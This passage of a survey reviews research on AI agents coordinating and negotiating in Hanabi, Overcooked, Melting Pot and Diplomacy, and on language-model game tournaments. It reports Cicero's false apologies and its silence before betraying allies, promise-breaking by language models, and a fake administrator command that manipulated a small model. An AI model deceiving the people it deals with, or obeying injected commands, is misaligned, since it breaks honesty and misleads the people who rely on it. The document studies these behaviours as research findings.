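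The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which they lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 shuffled decks, but never with the same person on the same deck. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 decks and lower on three. That is unlikely to be luck, though 15.75 is still far below the about 22 points that other-play agents score with one another.

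### When ordinary self-play is enough

Later work suggests self-play had failed partly because of how researchers configured it. Many training methods include a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained Hanabi agents with a larger bonus than usual. After training, the agents chose the action they rated highest.

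| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a small bonus, a slight early preference for one convention can reinforce itself until the agent depends on it. A large bonus keeps pushing the agent's choices back towards equal probability unless the game itself gives a reason to prefer one. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the training, a large enough bonus makes every starting point lead to the same strategy, so separately trained agents are fully compatible.

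The proof doesn't show that this strategy is any good. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play. The Hanabi result is also based on four or five agents per setting, all from the same code.

Most cross-play experiments pair agents from several runs of one program, whereas real strangers would write their own programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes cross-play look too easy. They built 22 versions of other-play for Yokai that differed in details such as network design and learning rate, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Using one program therefore seems reasonable when testing other-play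 in this game. However, every agent used the same basic method, so they were much more alike than an agent and a person would be.

### Overcooked and models of human partners

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve as many bowls as they can before time runs out. Some parts of the kitchen are so narrow that only one cook can pass at a time.

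Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether an agent needs a model of people to work well with them. They recorded pairs of people playing in five Overcooked kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. One agent learned to cook with this imitation as its partner, while others learned through self-play or in a population of learning agents. Each of 60 people recruited online then played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher with people than either of the other types. Agents trained only with other agents did very well with agents like themselves, but tended to rely on a partner who moved as efficiently and predictably as they did.

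Recording people is slow, and an imitation learned from a small sample copies their behaviour badly in unusual situations. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called fictitious co-play, which needs no recordings:

1. Train 32 agents separately through self-play, so that they develop different habits.
2. Save each agent at three stages: before it has learned anything, when it is about half as good as it will become, and at the end of training. This gives 96 partners.
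3. Train a new agent to score well with all 96, whose strategies stay fixed.

The early versions stand in for people who are clumsy or still learning. The new agent can't rely on having a skilled partner, so it has to adjust to what its partner does and do the remaining work itself. In an experiment with 114 people, the fictitious co-play agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a population of agents, or with a model that imitates people, and participants preferred it as a partner.

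Both studies compared their method with self-play, which may have done worse partly because of its settings. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked could keep improving with entropy bonuses up to 0.50, while earlier Overcooked studies they knew of had used 0.1 at most and sometimes as little as 0.005. They tested their agents only with one another, though, so this doesn't show that a larger bonus would have helped as much with people.

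### Human teammates in Hanabi

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) measured both the teams' scores and what people thought of their partners. Each of 29 participants played with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without being told which was which. There was no statistically significant difference in scores between the two, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding, and generally viewed the other-play agent negatively.

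A modest difference in scores could easily go undetected in a sample of 29, so the study doesn't show that the agents were equally good. But it does show that scores don't capture everything people care about. The other-play agent's style may be part of the explanation. Its designers had noticed that it often hinted a colour to mean "keep this card" and followed up with a number, which experienced players don't usually do. Partners can adapt to such a habit well enough to score points and still find the agent frustrating. Outside the experiment, people who dislike a partner can stop playing with it.

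Human data can bring an agent closer to people's conventions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a Hanabi agent in three steps:

1. They trained a network to imitate recorded human games, then used search to create stronger versions that still played much like people. The plain imitation averaged 19.72 points with itself, and the stronger versions between 21.81 and 22.66.
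2. They trained an agent to play well with all of these versions, with a penalty for choosing moves that people rarely make. It averaged about 23 points with them.
3. During games with real people, the agent also searched ahead, mainly to avoid serious mistakes in situations its training hadn't covered.

This agent outscored human experts when each was teamed with strangers of varied skill, without practice games or discussion. This is the strongest result for a Hanabi agent with human partners because it compares the agent with skilled people doing the same job. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with two agents and did better with this one than with an agent whose training partner was a plain imitation of human players, the approach of the 2019 Overcooked study.

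Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial partners that imitate people for their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained these partners on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website, and keep them on their own server so that nobody can train against them. Developers receive only 3,079 human games to learn from, and must register an experiment before their agent plays its 1,000 test games. Existing methods, including fictitious co-play and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, had considerable difficulty with the challenge.

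All the recorded games come from players who follow one family of written conventions. These players average more than 23 points in the published games, well above what the board game club scored with either agent in 2020. A good result with the artificial partners is therefore stronger evidence that the agent can play well with this community than that it can play well with a beginner.

### Melting Pot and unfamiliar populations

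In Hanabi and Overcooked, both partners want the same thing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, which also covers mixed-motive games. It separates the world and its rules, called the substrate, from the other agents in it. A developer can train agents in the substrate for as long as they like. For the test, some of these agents join a background population that the organisers trained in advance and that the developer's agents have never met. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents.

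In Clean Up, one of Melting Pot's substrates, players earn rewards by eating apples from an orchard beside a river. The apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, but cleaning it earns nothing, so each player would prefer that somebody else do it. An agent that always cleans is useful in a group that shares the work, but among free riders it may spend all its time cleaning while the others eat. An agent that never cleans prospers only while enough others do. To do well across the tests, an agent needs to recognise what kind of group it has joined.

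The tests also vary whether the developer's agents are in the majority or the minority. In the majority, they are tested on whether their way of playing still works when a few unfamiliar agents join, and in the minority, on whether they can fit in with an established group. The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 combinations of substrate and population, and a later version had more than 250. These tests revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that results in training had not.

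A 2023 contest used four of the substrates and attracted more than 600 participants. Several entries beat the organisers' baseline agents, which is evidence of progress on these tests. But the score is ambiguous in a way that Hanabi's isn't, because it counts only the reward of the developer's agents. Those agents can raise it as much by taking advantage of a generous population as by cooperating well.

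The 2024 Concordia contest applied the idea to language agents, which read a description of a social situation and reply with an attempted action. A language model acting as game master then determines what happens. The situations included friends choosing a pub, traders haggling over prices, and workers deciding whether to strike. Contestants designed the agents' memory and instructions, while the organisers supplied the underlying language model, so the contest mainly compared ways of using a model. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, found that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably in new situations. The agents did worst where success depended on persuading others or enforcing a norm.

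### Language models as partners

A language model is trained on text about many human conventions, including guides to Hanabi, so it doesn't need to develop its own through self-play. This could make it a better partner for strangers than a specialised agent, even if it plays less well.

In published tests, language models play Hanabi less well than specialised agents and experienced people. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with more than 23 for the best specialised agents and roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points after losing all three lives, so the models would have scored lower under the game's published rules. The models, which include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,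 date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models play.

The harness also had a large effect. Yao and colleagues reported 6 points for two copies of DeepSeek-R1, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. Most of the tests gave models a record of what each player knew about their own cards. When the models had to keep this record themselves, o3 lost about 1.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. A low score can therefore result from poor record-keeping as much as from misunderstanding a partner.

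Overcooked seems to suit language models better than Hanabi does. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Coordination* that models coordinated well when the right action depended mostly on the visible surroundings, as in Overcooked, but had more trouble when they had to consider a partner's beliefs, as in Hanabi. The models also coped better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained through self-play did.

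Ramesh and colleagues' own cross-play test supports the same conclusion. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between, whereas mixed teams of specialised agents had often scored far below either agent's own result. But the test covered only one pair of models, and neither had scored well enough with copies of itself to depend on a precise convention. Mismatched conventions lower a team's score less when it already makes many other mistakes.

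*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) removed most of those other mistakes by using tiny games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or take a 5-point penalty to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also give up for a small reward.

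The light is worth 10 points if Alice and Bob have agreed on a code. Otherwise Bob is as likely to read it wrongly as rightly, so a guess based on the light averages 0 points. Removing the wall guarantees 5, but most of the leading models used the light. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then treated "on" as the usual signal for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for the dog.

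Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall, so a lack of general ability doesn't fully explain the failure. Results for newer models were mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Models also didn't coordinate reliably with copies of themselves. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it almost stopped removing the wall and switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

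The same problem appeared in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. A common failure was that the player receiving a hint assumed every hinted card was meant to be played, while the player giving it did not share that assumption. Human players use both interpretations, so a model can know many conventions without knowing which one its partner is using.

Hayler and colleagues then gave both models a short written principle to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could equally well mean the opposite. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. The principle reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It works somewhat like other-play, since both discourage choices that a stranger could make the other way round. But in games that gave the models time to establish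 a convention as they played, the principle made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

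## Diplomacy: negotiation among seven players

Diplomacy players have to interpret what others tell them, as Hanabi players do with hints, but they also have to judge whether it is a lie. They can rarely gain ground without a neighbour's help, yet only one of them can win outright, and their promises to each other aren't binding.

### Why players need help and can't rely on it

The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each of the seven players controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players start with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. The first to hold 18 centres wins, but the surviving players can agree to a draw before then.

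Each game year has two rounds of movement, in spring and autumn. Before each round, players talk privately with anyone they like. Then they all write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. After the autumn round, players take over any centres they have occupied, then build or remove units to match the number of centres they hold.

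A single attacker can't force out a single defender. Suppose that a German fleet in the Skagerrak, the sea between Denmark and Norway, wants to take Sweden from a Russian fleet. Germany has no other unit close enough to help, but England has a fleet in Norway, which borders Sweden. Germany therefore has to ask England for support, perhaps by offering help against Russia later. By asking, Germany also reveals where its fleet is going. England can respond in several ways:

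| England's orders | Result |
|---|---|
| Norway supports Germany's move to Sweden | Two against one: Germany takes Sweden |
| Norway holds | One against one: the attack fails |
| Norway supports the Russian fleet in Sweden | One against two: the attack fails |
| Norway holds, and a second English fleet moves from the North Sea to Denmark | The attack fails, and England takes Denmark, which Germany had left empty |

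England's help can also fail even if England keeps its promise, because a Russian army in St Petersburg can attack Norway and cut off the support. Germany can tell afterwards whether England ordered the support, because everyone's orders become public. The other players see the orders too, but they don't know what England had promised.

Private messages make support for another player's unit much more effective. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined support orders in more than 150,000 human games. About one in seven was for another player's unit, whether or not the players could send messages. These orders made the difference between success and failure 23.6% of the time in games with private messages, but only 7.7% of the time in games without messages. The two kinds of game may attract different players, but the result makes sense because a support order has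 to match the other player's move exactly.

Most of the AI studies below score drawn games by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. If five players survive with 10, 8, 8, 4 and 4 centres, the leader scores 100/260, or 38%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Learning no-press play from human games

In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages and have to signal through their orders. They might show friendship by supporting a neighbour's unit that is in no danger, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

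Paquette and colleagues trained a network called DipNet to predict human players' orders. It correctly predicted 61% of individual orders when given the same player's preceding ones, but only 23.5% of players' complete sets of orders. It still beat Albert, the strongest earlier program, which followed hand-written rules. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 29% of its games outright, while one Albert against six DipNets won 6%.

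Further training through self-play left DipNet's rating about the same but made it worse at cooperating. Only 5.3% of the support it gave other players made a difference, down from 10.2%.

In 2020, Anthony and colleagues tried to improve on imitation while staying close to human play. Their best-response method starts with a network that imitates people, looks for orders that do better against the other players' expected behaviour, and trains the network to choose those orders. One version responds to a mixture of past strategies, as in fictitious play, to slow the drift away from human play. In a later test among ten kinds of program, this version averaged 9%, compared with 6% for the imitation network it started from.

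### A program that was superhuman with two players but not with seven

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. The main obstacle was the enormous number of possible orders. DORA deals with this by considering only a small set of candidates:

1. One network proposes sets of orders for each player, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to.
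2. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among these candidates.
3. It looks for better candidates by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in a plan that already looks good.
4. It plays the resulting strategy and trains both networks on what it has found.

Step 3 matters because random orders are almost always useless. In one position, France was doing well unless Austria found one of only two combinations of orders, which random sampling would find about once in a million tries.

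The researchers first tested DORA in a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and huge choice of orders but no alliances. Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before their official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it was still easy to exploit. A program trained to beat it scored at least 86%.

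DORA did much worse in the seven-player game. Each row below shows one agent's average score against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and searches one turn ahead. The last two rows are for a version of DORA's method that started from human games and kept using human-like orders as its candidates.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
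| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Version started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Whichever agent was alone usually did badly, even when its opponents came from a second run of the same training. The same problem occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative game. Allies in Diplomacy have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and an agent that doesn't share the other players' conventions has no useful allies. DORA shows how self-play can fail in a game where its guarantee doesn't apply.

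### Keeping self-play close to human behaviour

The next program, Diplodocus, had to stay compatible with people while becoming stronger than the people it had learned from. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, changed what each player in self-play tries to maximise. Instead of the expected score alone, it is

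expected score − λ × distance from human play

where the distance measures how far a strategy's probabilities are from those of a network that imitates people. Once the planning calculation has settled, the probability of a set of orders is proportional to

τ × e^(Q/λ)

Here τ is the probability that a person would choose these orders, and Q is their expected score. The Stratego program Ataraxos uses a formula of the same form, but it keeps its choices close to those of its own network instead of those of people.

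Suppose that people in some position support their neighbour 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that attacking would raise the expected score by two percentage points. These are invented numbers, and the value of λ decides how much the small advantage counts:

| λ | Support the neighbour | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.001 | Almost never | Almost always |

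Diplodocus models the other players as having different values of λ, from high values that keep a player close to how the average person acts to low values that let the player look harder for an advantage. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with a very low λ, so it takes the best action it can find against roughly human play.

Four programs each played 50 games in a 200-game tournament, with one program and six people in every game. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion. One of the programs, BRBot, had learned only to do well against players that imitate people.

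| Player | Rank by Elo among 43 | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how closely they stayed to human play during training. Both clearly beat the 14.3% average, but the researchers acknowledge that the error margins are too wide to show that either was better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. DORA's result is good evidence that self-play alone was the wrong preparation for human opponents.

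Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a Diplodocus version as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Cooperating with Diplodocus could be risky. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, the expert player Markus Zijlstra describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus first moved into one of his home centres, which players normally treat as an act of war. The two couldn't exchange messages, but it then repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it, which he took as an offer to work together. Once he had left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

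### How Cicero turns a plan into messages

Later in 2022, Meta, the company that owns Facebook, introduced Cicero, which plays the full game with messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system in which one part plans and another part writes:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's conversation with another player, then predicts the orders that the two of them are likely to give.
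2. A planning step adjusts the prediction towards orders that would benefit the player giving them, using the method behind Diplodocus. Cicero has no separate lie detector. If a player would gain by breaking a promise, this step makes the promise count for less.
3. Cicero chooses the orders that should do best against the predicted ones, with a small preference for those that fit what it has already said.
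4. For each conversation it forms an intent, which consists of its own planned orders and the orders it wants from the other player. It picks the latter from those that the player might plausibly give.
5. A language model writes possible messages that fit the intent, the board and the conversation so far.
6. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, or would probably lower Cicero's score, for example by warning the target of an attack.
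7. Cicero updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it plays the latest version.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to stop fighting England. If England agrees and asks for Cicero's fleet to withdraw, Cicero plans to withdraw it. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero plans an attack on Edinburgh instead. If England agrees but demands that Cicero also move its armies away from the coast, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps the armies where they are.

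The researchers trained Cicero's language model on messages paired with intents. The orders that people eventually gave would have been poor labels, because people lie and change their minds, so the researchers used another model, trained on conversations that seemed truthful, to infer the orders each message implied. Experts judged that 93% of the trained model's messages fitted Cicero's plan before any filtering, compared with 83% for a version that wrote without intents.

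The filters often made mistakes. In tests on small sets of messages, the first caught 83% of the nonsense and the second caught 65% of the messages that contradicted Cicero's intent. In 62% of comparisons, experts preferred a message that passed the third filter to one that it rejected.

### Cicero's league results

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games.

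The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% means the six other players must have averaged 12.4%. Saying that Cicero scored more than double their average therefore adds no information to its own score. The rankings are more useful. They support the claim in the paper's title that Cicero reached human level, but they don't show that it was superhuman, since at least one regular player ranked higher.

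The opponents did not know they were playing a program, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed. One player later mentioned a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts. Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and that slower games with more detailed negotiation would be harder for it.

The league could not show how much of Cicero's success came from its messages.

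### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's negotiating from its tactics. They first ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary Cicero messages, only messages about specific moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference easily explained by chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

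This is good evidence that Cicero can play well without meaningful conversation. It is weaker evidence about Cicero's effect on people, because copies of the same program already make similar predictions about one another's play.

The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people each and Cicero in the remaining places. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Cicero filled 59% of the places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Equal players would produce a result this lopsided only about 1% of the time. With each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did. However, the people were usually outnumbered by copies of a single program, which may have cooperated more easily with each other. The league was a fairer test of Cicero's strength because each game had one Cicero and six people.

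To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded which orders each player intended to give before negotiation began. They counted an attempt as successful if another player suggested a different move and the player then made it. People and Cicero made suggestions at about the same rate per message, but not with the same success:

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
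|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were therefore about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's mind. Unlike the league players, the people in these games knew that some of the others were programs, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. Some may have ignored good suggestions because a machine made them. The measure also counts every change equally, whether or not it helped the player who proposed it. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Cicero won mainly through persuasion.

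### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests on the link between messages and plans. When Cicero describes its orders for the current turn, they are supposed to match its plan at that moment.

Cicero can still mislead an ally in several ways. It might promise a move it plans to make, then change its plan after a message from another player without telling the ally. The intent filter also misses some contradictions. Another filter blocks messages that would hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero can keep an attack secret by saying nothing.

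Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for broken promises by converting messages into specific moves and comparing them with the orders that followed:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken promises | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

When the researchers checked a sample of the flagged messages, only about half were real broken promises, and the method can't detect a broken promise of a general alliance. The percentages are therefore rough, but they suggest that Cicero sometimes broke specific promises, though less often than people did.

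Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, since they identified only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. People also admitted telling Cicero 273 lies. Per message, they lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other.

The most damaging account of Cicero's honesty comes from Zijlstra, who co-wrote the Cicero paper. He confirms that it generally did not lie about its planned moves. But once it had decided to betray a player, he says, it stopped writing to them because the filter rejected every honest message. After a move it expected an ally to dislike, it often apologised in the next round, saying it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. It presumably learned this excuse from human games. Players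 often accepted it and went on cooperating, at least the first time.

The excuse was false, since Cicero had read the message and rejected the proposal. Checking messages against planned orders would not catch it, because the excuse was about the past. "Largely honest" therefore fairly describes Cicero's messages about its next moves, but is too generous about how it treated its allies.

### General-purpose language models at the table

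Cicero's language model needed training on millions of messages from human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. The harness describes the board in text, including the enemies and supply centres nearest to each unit, and lists every legal order. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other power, from enemy to ally.

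In the main test, the model under evaluation plays France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Players exchange up to three rounds of messages before they move, and games end by the game year 1925. The score rewards survival, supply centres and early wins. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best among more than a dozen models, and larger models generally beat smaller ones, although many margins of error overlapped. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the harness had listed the legal ones.

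Since every model played France against the same weak opponents, a high score doesn't show that a model could negotiate with strong players or manage a more exposed country, such as Austria. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would play.

The prompt had a large effect on play. Without aggressive instructions, small models tended to keep their units in place. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions, the last of which told models that holding never wins. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. The size of this improvement is uncertain with so few games, but a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The main test used the plainer instructions, so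 a low score may partly reflect a cautious default style that one paragraph of advice could change.

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to find the promises that four models made in eight games each, then to judge whether the next orders kept them. The table gives the percentage of each kind of promise that the model broke:

| Model | Staying neutral | Defending | Attacking together | Supporting a unit |
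|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |

The researchers suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires exactly the right order, and these models often got orders wrong. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the figures include mistakes as well as deliberate betrayals. They can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises.

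Another experiment tested persuasion by giving the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to improve relations with the other six powers, which all considered Turkey an enemy. Mistral-Small controlled those six. Lies changed Mistral-Small's attitude in 11% of attempts, and sincere apologies also did better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy, which had little effect. The most successful method, at 31%, was a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey. This worked because of a weakness in how a small language model handles instructions, and it would be useless against a person. The experiment measured only how Mistral-Small rated the relationship, not whether it then helped Turkey.

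### Scoring victories, promises and persuasion separately

In human games, negotiation and success seem to go together. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24, and use of the tactics was so closely tied to the number of sentences that the correlations may mostly reflect how much players talked. Players who are doing well may also have more to talk about.

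A program doesn't have to follow the human pattern. Cicero won often but persuaded people only half as well as other people did, so its win record would have been a misleading measure of its negotiating. Duffy and colleagues found another possible case in o3, which scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2 with messages, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points, which was statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. The study didn't test whether the two gaps differ by more than chance, but playing the same models with and without messages is a good way to find out what conversation contributes.

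There are good reasons to report winning, keeping promises and persuading separately. SPIN-Bench does some of this with its six negotiation measures. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark built on a two-player war game with hidden information and non-binding messages, also analyses what models say separately from who wins. In the last stage of a match, 28% of messages from losing models contained threats that the sender had no means to carry out, which could not be seen from the win rate alone.

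Separate scores for promise-keeping and persuasion also have problems. A player who makes no promises can't break any, so Cicero's silence before an attack would improve its record. A promise score should include how many promises a player made, whether it warned allies when its plans changed, and whether a broken promise was deliberate or the result of a badly written order. A persuasion score needs a record of what the other player intended beforehand, which Wongkamjan and colleagues collected. It also needs an estimate of whether the change helped the persuader, because otherwise talking an ally into a pointless move counts as much as talking them into a decisive one.

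It is also unclear what a good promise score would be. The rules allow betrayal, and a player who keeps every promise may lose to one who breaks a single promise at the right moment. Honesty matters for measuring skill at Diplomacy only through its effect on the result, but a win that depended on betrayal would count against trusting the agent in a real negotiation.

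## Tournaments between language models

The Diplomacy tests of ordinary language models gave each one the same weak opponents. That makes scores easy to compare, but a fixed opponent stops being useful once most models can beat it. *LLM Chess*, a public leaderboard, had this problem within about a year. It began in 2024 with an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and most models could barely compete. Some lost by attempting illegal moves, while others reached the 200-move limit without winning. GPT-4o mini drew one such game with only slightly more material than the random player. In 2025, models that reason at length before answering largely avoided both outcomes, so the leaderboard needed a rated chess engine as a second opponent.

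Tournaments between models need no judge either, and they get harder as companies release better models. Although the models have probably been trained on many chess games, most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. Google gave similar reasons for launching the Game Arena, now the largest of these tournaments.

### From a chess exhibition to ten games

The Game Arena, which runs on the data science platform Kaggle, held its first event in August 2025, a chess knockout between eight models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, and beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Language models were known for illegal moves and absurd resignations, as *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* noted at the time. The Spectator's *llm chess* called the quality of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate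 rather than disqualification.

A knockout can't rank models that never meet, so the organisers also had every pair play more than 40 games. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the resulting ratings, estimated on a human scale, as 1,686 for o3 and 1,395 for Grok 4. With that gap, o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4 and, if no games were drawn, win four in a row about half the time. The one-sided final is therefore consistent with these ratings.

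By November 2026, the Game Arena had grown to 39 models and ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* reports the results of 147,015 episodes, where an episode is one game or, in poker, a match of 100 hands. Half of the games are board games with perfect information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, in which players try to join all their pieces into one group. The other five are:

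- **Poker**, the two-player no-limit version.
- **Dark Hex**, the connection game with hidden stones.
- **Bargaining**, in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs. Neither knows how much the other values each item, and both get nothing if they can't agree.
- **Word Association**, a team game like Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find the right words on a grid.
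- **Coin Game**, in which two teammates who can't communicate have to collect coins in each other's preferred colours.

The organisers turn all this into one rating per model in four steps:

1. Two models play each other in both orders from the same starting conditions, such as the same shuffled deck. This matters because moving first can be a large advantage. In Dark Hex, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games.
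2. Each episode counts as a win, a draw or a loss.
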